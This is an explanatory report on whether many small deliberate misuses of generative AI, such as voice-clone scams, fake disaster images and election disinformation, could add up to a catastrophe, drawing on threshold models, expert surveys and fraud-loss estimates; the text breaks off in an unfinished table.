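# Can Many Small AI Misuses Add Up to a Catastrophe?

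## What counts as a small misuse, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech and video on request. People misuse it to defraud strangers, fabricate evidence and influence elections. Most of these acts do limited damage, but there are many of them, and researchers disagree about their combined effect. Some argue that together they could be catastrophic, ruining public trust or the institutions that depend on it. Others reply that the harms are bounded, that societies adapt, and that existing law and online platform rules are the right tools against them.

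In one such fraud, in July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered a call that seemed to come from her daughter's number. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and saying she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. Brightwell lost $15,000. The Independent reported that she told a local television station nobody could have convinced her the voice was not her daughter's. Her daughter later wrote that someone had cloned her voice with AI. That claim rests on the family's account.

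In December of the same year, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England, a fake picture, probably made with AI, spread on social media. It appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. The bridge was sound, but Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped services across it for about an hour and a half to inspect it, and 32 trains ran late, according to *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025).

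Neither case comes close to a disaster. Brightwell's loss fell on one family, and the railway already had a procedure for doubtful reports. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). A hoax telephone call about a cracked bridge might have stopped the same trains.

Each of these acts is a small misuse, meaning one deliberate harmful use of AI that does limited damage on its own. Honest errors, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong polling date, don't count because they aren't deliberate. Aggregate harm is the total damage from many small misuses by many unconnected people. Because the people are unconnected, no single arrest or account ban would prevent more than a small fraction of the harm.

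AI's added share, the part of a harm that would not have happened without AI, is easy to overestimate. Scammers posed as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed, and a good mimic might have taken Brightwell's $15,000 without any software. If a mimic would have succeeded, AI's added share of her loss is zero, however convincing the clone was.

### Fraud, disinformation and election manipulation

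Much of the vocabulary for these misuses comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into a common scheme. Its fraud category covers the use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, from scams and blackmail to cheating in school. Scams matter most for aggregate harm because they take money from many people and leave some record in bank accounts and police files.

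Synthetic disinformation is false content that someone makes with AI to mislead the public. It includes deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that pass for recordings of real people or events, as well as text produced in bulk. The bridge picture belongs here, although its maker may have only wanted attention. The damage is harder to price than a theft because, besides measurable costs such as late trains, it can include passengers trusting the next warning a little less.

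Election manipulation uses the same tools to change how people vote, whether they vote, or whether they accept the result. It is often an influence operation, a coordinated and concealed effort to change what a public believes or does. Slattery and colleagues put political manipulation and other large-scale disinformation in a single category. The methods overlap, but an election happens on a set date and its winner holds office for years. A falsehood that would fade within a month can therefore matter a great deal if it spreads two days before the vote.

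### Where the catastrophic threshold lies

Part of the dispute is about whether a developer's safety framework or its usage policy should cover these misuses. A safety framework is the developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model crosses a threshold. Crossing one can delay a release until the developer has built adequate safeguards. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the models. The developer enforces it mainly after release, by monitoring use and banning accounts.

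OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest attention for "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The definition doesn't include damage to institutions, so a campaign that discredited a national election would meet it only if it also caused casualties or economic damage on that scale. In this revision of the framework, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

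*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It reports a Delphi study, in which panel members answer questions anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts on the panel used a rubric with five levels of severity. The top level begins at more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or harm to a civilisation that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. The experts gave most of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.

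A brief local stoppage like the one in Lancaster falls in the rubric's first level, "negligible", and a $15,000 loss like Brightwell's falls in the second, "minor". Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns also rank as "minor". Systematic voter suppression is "substantial", an authoritarian takeover is "severe", and only a global collapse reaches the top level. Someone who considers a stolen national election a catastrophe in itself is therefore using a much lower threshold than the panel did.

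Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is rough. They doubt that its columns match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. In pilot testing, the top level began at $10 billion in damage, but they raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

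OpenAI uses a second, far lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's systemic risks include any material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". The framework also lists harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, but sets no numerical threshold for it. Google DeepMind (2025) also tests for harmful manipulation that could cause harm "at severe scale", but its announcement of the test didn't define that scale with a number.

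| Definition | People | Money | Institutions | How the harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Absent | For the risks it tracks, the harm must be immediate or beyond repair |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Harmful manipulation listed, without a number | Per incident, for deaths and money |
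| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Over five years |

Catastrophic harm is damage above a very high threshold of deaths, financial losses or collapsed institutions, and the term means little unless the speaker says what that threshold is.

### One event, one year or ten

The period over which losses are counted matters as much as the amount. No single scam is a catastrophe. About 6.7 million losses the size of Brightwell's would add up to $100 billion, but a rule applied to each incident separately would exclude them all.

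The damage from small misuses looks larger when it is added up over a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) combined victim surveys from Britain and the United States with figures on security spending, and estimated that cybercrime, including online fraud, costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 20%, the extra damage would be $100 billion a year. A 2% rise would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. By comparison, WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of malicious software, cost $10 billion at the high end of the estimates, or about 2% of the yearly total.

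These percentages depend on an uncertain estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To add $100 billion in a year, AI would have to double cybercrime if the true cost is at the low end of that range, but increase it by only 10% if the cost is at the high end.

Over a decade, an even smaller increase is enough to reach the threshold. A steady 2% rise on the central estimate, which would trouble few people in any one year, adds up to $100 billion after ten years. Long windows are somewhat suspect for this reason, because almost any persistent cost, including that of road accidents or tax evasion, becomes a catastrophe if we count it for long enough.

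Even within a single year, losses can add up to more than a threshold for catastrophe without resembling one. The Delphi study's rubric describes a financial loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse". The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to a summary in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), yet the American economy did not collapse that year. Losses on that scale ruin some households and burden many more, but they are spread across a very large country, and much of the money goes to criminals instead of vanishing. A person can accept that the total exceeds the threshold and still deny that it is a catastrophe, or can answer that a harm does not become acceptable because its victims are scattered.

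### Four claims in one argument

The case that small misuses could add up to a catastrophe depends on four claims: the misuses are numerous, AI adds a substantial share of the harm, the total passes a stated threshold, and the damage cannot be repaired in time. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Counting shows that the misuses are numerous. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025, and listed 22,364 of them with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint. The true number of cases may well be higher, as the FBI acknowledged, according to iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Many victims never complain, and some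 who do don't know that AI wrote the messages they received. Others may mistake a human impersonator's voice for AI. Surveys of the general population can reach victims who never complained, but respondents can still be wrong about whether AI was used. For disinformation and election manipulation, the nearest equivalents are counts of the fakes that researchers collect and of the accounts that platforms and AI developers remove, and those counts depend on how hard anyone looks.

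Estimating how much harm AI adds means comparing our world with one that has the same criminals and propagandists but no AI, which nobody can observe. Complaints that mention AI accounted for about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI. This share overestimates the harm AI added to the extent that those frauds would have succeeded anyway, but it also misses undetected uses of AI. Experiments can help by giving AI to one group of people but not another and comparing what each achieves. Trends in total losses help less. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that cybercrime data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual rise due to AI. They propose watching other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many workers scam operations employ. A full account would also subtract the crimes that AI helps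 defenders prevent.

To check whether financial harm passes a threshold, multiply the number of misuses by the average loss and by the fraction of that loss that AI added. At $40,000 a case, reaching $100 billion takes 2.5 million cases a year if AI added all of the loss, and 5 million if it added half. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost the United States $6.3 billion in 2025. At that rate, losses would total $63 billion over a decade, which is below the $100 billion threshold. If they grew by a quarter each year, roughly the rate at which the Federation's estimate of all online losses rose in 2025, the total would pass $100 billion in the eighth year. Deaths and institutional damage can't be added up this way. The evidence for them has to be either a traceable chain from false content to a riot, a bank run or a failed election, or a measured decline in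 trust that other causes don't explain.

The last claim, that repair comes too late, depends on speed, because harm accumulates only when new damage arrives faster than people can undo the old. Network Rail fixed the Lancaster stoppage the same morning or night, and a million such stoppages spread over many years would still leave the railway running. A bank can refund a customer, and a newspaper can correct a story, though some readers will miss the correction. An election result is much harder to reverse once the winner has taken office. The relevant evidence is how long recovery takes after a wave of fraud or a successful fake, whether losses level off once banks and platforms change their procedures, and whether trust returns after a scandal or settles at a lower level. Similarly, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if the harm would strike at once or have no feasible remedy.

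## How could many small harms become one very large one?

Harms done by many unconnected people can grow into a very large one in three ways. Losses can add up. Damage can build with little visible effect until it reaches a critical level and a crowd or market changes all at once. Harms can also interact, making one another worse.

### Addition

The simplest way for small harms to become a large one is for their losses to add up, but the total is meaningful only if the losses share a unit, were caused by AI, and last. Someone has to put a price on late trains, lost votes and damaged reputations before adding them to stolen money, and people who disagree about the prices will disagree about the total.

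How large the total harm becomes depends partly on how long the losses last. Suppose that each year misuse does 10 units of new damage and people repair half of the outstanding damage. The outstanding damage rises until it levels off at 20 units, where yearly repair equals the 10 units of new damage. If people repair only a tenth each year, the damage levels off at 100 units. In general, it levels off at the new damage per year divided by the fraction repaired each year, and if people repair nothing, it grows without limit.

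The same amount of misuse can cause more or less lasting harm depending on how much of the damage is repaired, so a forecast that adds small harms up to a catastrophe needs to estimate repair as well as count misuses. Adding up ten years of fraud losses to reach $100 billion ignores repair, because it treats all the money stolen in the first year as still missing in the tenth. That is true for some victims. A pensioner may never replace stolen savings, while a large company may make up the same loss within weeks.

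When private losses have led to a breakdown of public order, as in Albania after its pyramid schemes collapsed in 1997, people were reacting to one another as well as to their own losses. So adding up individual harms also doesn't explain why a society would break down.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how such reactions can produce sudden change. His main example was a riot, in which each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 riots unprompted, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

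In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, the thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Two rioters bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter. Two people are waiting for a second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

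The two crowds are almost identical, with an average threshold of 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. Yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a violent mob and the second as a single troublemaker among peaceful citizens. Granovetter argued that we can't infer what a crowd's members are like from what the crowd does.

He also varied the thresholds' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread, while keeping their average the same. Suppose 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up rioting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all of them do if it is 12.5. The jump comes at about 12.2, and someone tracking only the average would see no change because it stays at 25.

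A small misuse could tip a crowd like this. In the version where only one person riots, suppose a convincing fake video makes it look as though two people are rioting. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, raising the apparent total to four, and the riot would spread to all 100, which is 99 more rioters than without the fake. In the original crowd, the same fake would have changed nothing because everyone was going to riot anyway.

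AI can therefore add almost all of the harm or none of it, depending on facts about the crowd that the maker of the fake doesn't know. A false rumour passed on by word of mouth could have tipped the second crowd just as well. If one fake can push a society over its threshold, many other things could too, and preventing the fake might only postpone the riot.

The model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, that thresholds stay fixed and that no police arrive. Bank runs work similarly, since some depositors withdraw their money only when enough others do. But to measure real people's thresholds, a researcher would need to know what each person would do in situations that haven't happened yet.

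This makes threshold arguments hard to test. Surveys of trust mostly report averages, and a country whose average has barely moved could be close to a sudden change or far from one. A flat average is therefore less reassuring than it seems, but it isn't evidence of danger either.

### Interaction

Harms interact when one changes the size or likelihood of another. A thief who steals customer records from a bank makes it easier for someone else to pose as that bank. A false story that the bank is failing could then make customers more likely to believe a message telling them to move their money.

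The total harm depends heavily on how much further harm each unit causes. If each unit causes another half unit, which causes another quarter, and so on, the total is twice the original harm. If each unit causes another nine tenths of a unit, the total is ten times the original. If each unit causes one or more further units, the harm keeps growing until something outside the process stops it.

Some harms reduce later harm. A family that has heard about cloned voices may agree on a password, and an editor who has published one fake photograph will probably check the next one more carefully. If each unit of harm prevented half a unit of later harm, the total would fall to two thirds of the original. Misuses can also strengthen one another, and we need evidence to determine which effect is larger.

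Harms can also interact by weakening society's ability to repair damage. In the example above, when people repaired a tenth of the damage each year instead of half, the outstanding damage grew fivefold without any increase in misuse. If fraud and fakes weaken the police forces, newspapers and courts that help repair the damage, a constant amount of misuse could do more and more harm.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

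*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) combines all three routes in one argument. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on the subject have mostly imagined a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a modest shock makes it fail.

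Her argument starts with many different AI systems each doing limited damage in some part of society. The damage spreads along particular connections, for instance from the economy into politics, and disruptions from different sources amplify one another. As they pile up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen existing problems than to prompt a repair. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread from system to system, and recovery becomes impossible.

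To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this world, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

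Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Errors in AI systems also disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments preoccupied with their own emergencies can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

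Related research uses "polycrisis" for crises in several systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes slow-moving stresses from the sudden events that trigger a crisis, and describes three kinds of link between crises: a shared stress can weaken several systems at once, a crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, and crises in two systems can make each other worse.

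On a polycrisis view of AI, widespread fraud and fakery would be a shared stress on banks, news organisations and election authorities, because they all need to know who is speaking and whether a record is genuine. A single cheap technique, such as voice cloning, could then weaken institutions that otherwise have little to do with each other. This is a plausible reason to study the misuses together, but it doesn't establish how large the stress is or how much those institutions can bear.

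### Which steps have evidence

The early steps of the accumulative argument are well supported. Local disruptions already happen, as Brightwell's loss and the delayed trains in Lancaster show. There is also evidence that failures can cascade in some systems. Kasirzadeh cites research on how the failure of one power station can spread through an electrical grid and how a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.

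In those systems, however, engineers and regulators can trace the connections. An overloaded power line shifts a measurable load onto neighbouring lines. Nothing comparable is known about how a faked photograph in one town affects a bank's ability to detect fraud, or how a stolen pension affects the conduct of an election.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that small disruptions steadily weaken society's ability to recover. Kasirzadeh supports this claim with reasons and analogies but no measurements. Some steps in the argument have partial support. For example, she cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues that found self-censorship in several societies and a correlation with AI surveillance. But that study concerns what governments do to their citizens, so it provides little evidence about the effect of scams or fake videos made by unconnected people.

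She hasn't measured a threshold either. Her diagram of the two hypotheses includes a line marked "critical threshold", but she explains that the line is only illustrative and that the time axis has no particular units. She leaves the values of critical thresholds to other work, and writes that researchers still have to build models of the feedback involved, test them against history and experiments, and find signals that a threshold is approaching.

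Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. Carbon dioxide from different countries mixes in the atmosphere, and scientists can measure its concentration each year. But there is no equivalent measure of a society's resilience, so we can't add up how much a scam in Florida and a fake bridge in Lancaster weaken it.

Her scenario is also a poor illustration of a modest trigger, because a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents would itself be a catastrophe. In the rubric Saeri and colleagues used for their expert study, a loss of power in several countries is enough to reach the highest level of infrastructure damage. The scenario shows how a weakened society might handle a huge shock badly, which is easier to believe than the claim that a small shock could destroy it.

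Much of the damage to society in the scenario comes from causes other than small misuses. Mass unemployment comes from ordinary commercial decisions, and constant surveillance comes from governments. A laboratory that uses AI to make a deadlier pathogen is attempting a single act of enormous harm. Without these, only fraud, fakes and propaganda remain, and it is unclear whether they would do enough damage for the later steps to follow. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make another accumulative argument, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their labour, but it doesn't rest on misuse either.

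### Objections and replies

People disagree partly about what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word for "a single decisive event", which would exclude harms that only add up, however large the total. Her hypothesis fits his definition better than it seems to, because the collapse she describes also has a decisive moment, when the trigger arrives. She and Ord would differ mainly over whether to study that moment or the years of damage that let the trigger cause a collapse.

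Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

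The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but also that connections can help with recovery. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence across borders, and companies developed vaccines within a year. Several million people died, yet most economies were growing again in 2021. To answer the objection fully, Kasirzadeh would need a reason to think that AI misuse damages the means of recovery more than a pandemic did. Her account of distrust could provide one if measurements supported it.

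Another objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society. She thinks this complexity calls for better monitoring, with warning signs for each sector and computer simulations of how harms compound.

This is a good argument for research, but the hypothesis is hard to test. It allows for temporary recoveries, so a year in which trust improves and fraud falls doesn't count against it. A society that seems stable may be resilient, or it may be growing more fragile in ways nobody is monitoring. Until supporters of the hypothesis say what they would expect to observe if it were false, we can treat it as a warning but can't judge how likely the catastrophe is.

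### What 272 experts estimated

Without measurements, the best available numbers are expert opinions, and the largest source of them for these risks is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. They did this first for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and then for a scenario in which organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

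False or misleading information is among the five risks with the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
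| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Experts rated false information almost level with the others in average severity, but clearly less likely to cause a catastrophe. They therefore placed more of their points in the middle of the scale, on serious but limited harm. That fits the idea of many small and medium harms better than the idea that these harms usually end in collapse.

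Three other risks in the study are closer to the deliberate misuses at issue here: disinformation and influence at scale, fraud and scams, and the loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common set of facts. All three had a lower average severity than false information. In the scenario with pragmatic steps, the experts put only five of the 24 risks above 10% and none below 5%. These three were not among the five, so their estimates must lie between 5% and 10%.

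Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1%, and the loss of consensus reality by 21.6%, or about 60 people in each case. These percentages measure how widespread the worry is, not how likely those experts thought a catastrophe was.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The 12.8% is an average of experts' beliefs, not a rate of catastrophe measured over many five-year periods with advanced AI. At most 71 experts rated false information, and an average can hide a lot of disagreement. The same figure could come from 71 people who all answered close to 12.8%, or from seven who answered 80% and 64 who answered about 5.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

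The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1% for this estimate. The interval shows roughly how far the average might move with a different selection of similar experts. If AI risk specialists as a group are too pessimistic or too optimistic, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic. The experts are not forecasters with proven records, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a figure ten times lower than 12.8% would be about 1.3%.

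The rubric's top level also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, although the financial loss would be a far smaller disaster. Experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, so two people who gave the same probability could have had very different disasters in mind.

The category also doesn't match deliberate misuse. The definition of false information shown to the experts covered AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread incorrect or deceptive content, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Fraud and disinformation campaigns belonged to other categories. Some experts ignored this boundary. One expert rating false information cited scams, estimated that they cost nearly $10 billion a year in Australia alone, and doubted that anyone could keep the worldwide harm below $100 billion over five years.

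That expert was adding up yearly losses, since $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and included scam losses that would have occurred without AI. The survey's wording didn't rule this out. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, presents the question as how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a given risk. One participant, commenting on a different risk, asked whether this meant the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

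Attributing harm to AI is even harder for the loss of consensus reality. One expert listed the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID-19 to show how much harm a divided public can cause. These harms are enormous, but AI's added share of them could be very small. Another expert, rating false information, thought the extra harm from AI was limited, because people take in only so much information and already believe false claims from conventional sources such as television news.

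The study also leaves out the interactions on which the accumulative hypothesis depends. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate each risk separately, and didn't ask how likely several were to occur together. They acknowledge that disinformation and the erosion of trust are linked, even though their categories separate them. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not make up for this omission, because the same catastrophe could be counted in several categories. However, one participant thought toxic content, such as hate speech and incitement to violence, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself within five years, and expected that it would take other failures at the same time, such as the widespread collapse of institutions.

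## How large are the losses from AI-assisted fraud, and could they become catastrophic?

The damage from fraud is easier to add up than the damage from other small misuses, because victims lose money and some report how much. But the highest estimate of what Americans lost to fraud in 2025 is about nine times the lowest, and nobody has measured how much of that loss AI caused.

### What AI changes in a scam

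Most people a scammer contacts never pay, so a scam is profitable only if the few who do pay cover the cost of contacting everyone. Suppose one person in a thousand loses $5,000, so the scammer takes in an average of $5 per person contacted. The scammer loses money if each conversation costs $10 in wages, but makes $4 per person if it costs $1. By making conversations cheaper, AI can make it profitable to target people whom scammers wouldn't have bothered to approach before, even when it is no more persuasive than a human.

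AI also helps with the deception itself. Scammers can now write fluently in languages they don't speak, so clumsy grammar is no longer much of a warning. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes emails that imitate a chief executive's style, cloned voices used to request wire transfers or impersonate a relative in trouble, and fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. People have doctored recordings for decades, as the FBI notes, but good fakes used to take skill and time.

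AI probably adds more to fraud losses by helping scammers carry on long conversations than by imitating voices. An investment or romance scam can involve weeks of friendly messages before anyone mentions money. According to the FBI, AI lets investment scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations, with each target seeing a different one. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported in 2025. Scams that imitate a loved one in distress accounted for a little over $5 million.

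| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Fake business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
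| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Posing as the government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | $24,600 | $27,200 |

Across all types of crime, people who mentioned AI in their complaints lost about $40,000 on average, roughly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from differences in the types of crime reported. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, made up about a fifth of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Compared with the average for the same type of fraud, AI-related losses were higher for investment scams and lower for romance and tech support scams. The average AI-related loss for fake business emails was also high, but it is based on only 135 complaints. Victims who lost a lot may also have looked more closely at how the scam worked, making them more likely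 to notice AI.

Even when conversations cost less, scammers still need a way to collect and hide the money, and their targets have limited patience. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, 41% said they already faced an attempted scam at least once a day. If the number of attempts tripled, many of these people might stop answering strangers.

### From $16 billion to $148 billion

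In 2025 Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FBI's total was higher, at $20.9 billion, partly because it includes businesses' losses and some crimes other than fraud, such as data breaches. The FTC's total, however, includes offline fraud. Some victims complain to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

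| Estimate | Year | Losses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | About 3 million reports from consumers |
| FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | About 1 million complaints of internet crime |
| Gallup | 2025 | $68 billion | Survey of adults, scaled up to the whole country |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2024 | $119 billion | FBI total multiplied by 7.1 |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148.2 billion | FBI total multiplied by 7.1 |

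Gallup's total is higher than the agencies' because its survey reached people who had never complained to the government. But its published figures seem inconsistent at first, because multiplying its 15.1 million victims by its average loss of $5,578 gives $84 billion instead of $68 billion.

The two figures cover different people. The 15.1 million are adults who fell for a scam themselves, while the $5,578 average also includes scams on other members of their households. For the national total, Gallup used only the respondents' own losses, which averaged $4,371. It multiplied this by 5.8% of the country's 267.2 million adults, or 15.5 million people, to get about $68 billion. Gallup doesn't explain why it used slightly more than its headline figure of 15.1 million victims, but the difference changes the total by less than $2 billion.

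A bigger problem is that the average depends on a few large losses. The median loss was only $500, and about 300 people in the sample had fallen for a scam themselves. One more victim in the sample with a $500,000 loss would have raised the national estimate by roughly $25 billion. Gallup's 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked only about each household's costliest scam, which lowers the total. Counting money that victims later got back raises it, although two-thirds of them recovered nothing.

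The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) starts instead from the FBI's total for reported losses. In a 2017 survey, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 14% of fraud victims had told the police. The Federation therefore assumed that about one-seventh of the money lost is reported to the FBI, and multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1. This raised the 2024 figure from $16.6 billion to about $119 billion. In July 2026, the Federation applied the same multiplier to the FBI's new total and estimated losses of $148.2 billion, including $125.6 billion from scams alone.

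The Federation openly assumes that dollars go unreported at the same rate as incidents, but Gallup's results suggest that larger losses are reported more often. Victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Large losses make up most of the money, so the assumption would make the multiplier too high. On the other hand, many reports to local police never reach the FBI, which would make it too low. Only 7% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to federal law enforcement.

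The result can be checked against the survey that the 14% came from. In that survey, the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that Americans lost just over $3.2 billion to personal financial fraud in 2017. That is about 2.3 times the $1.4 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, according to American Security Today. Multiplying the FBI's figure by 7.1 would have given nearly $10 billion, three times the Bureau's estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI's figure included businesses and the survey didn't, but it doesn't support the Federation's description of its own estimate as a floor.

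Other estimates are higher still, mostly because researchers define fraud differently. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) counted 3.0 million victims in the Bureau's survey. An FTC survey for the same year counted about 40 million, according to Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017*. The most common type of fraud in the FTC survey was worthless weight-loss products. The FTC also estimated total losses of $137.4 billion for 2022 after adjusting for unreported cases, compared with $9 billion reported. Americans for Financial Reform's *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams* cites another FTC estimate of $195.9 billion.

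These corrections can produce odd results. The FTC estimated that older Americans lost up to $81.5 billion in a year, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, although they reported only $2.4 billion. That upper estimate exceeds Gallup's central estimate for adults of all ages. Gallup's figure is the best available for individuals because it comes from asking a representative sample what they lost, but it supports "tens of billions of dollars" better than it supports exactly $68 billion.

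### AI's added share

AI-related complaints account for 4.3% of the losses reported to the FBI. In Gallup's survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, as far as the victims could tell. If those scams cost as much on average as the others, they account for about $8.2 billion of the $68 billion in losses. If they cost nearly twice the average, as the AI-related scams reported to the FBI did, they account for about $16 billion.

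We don't know how much of this money scammers would have stolen without AI, so the last three columns below show the results for different guesses.

| Share of the $68 billion in which AI featured | Losses involving AI | Added by AI, if it caused all of them | If it caused half | If it caused a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
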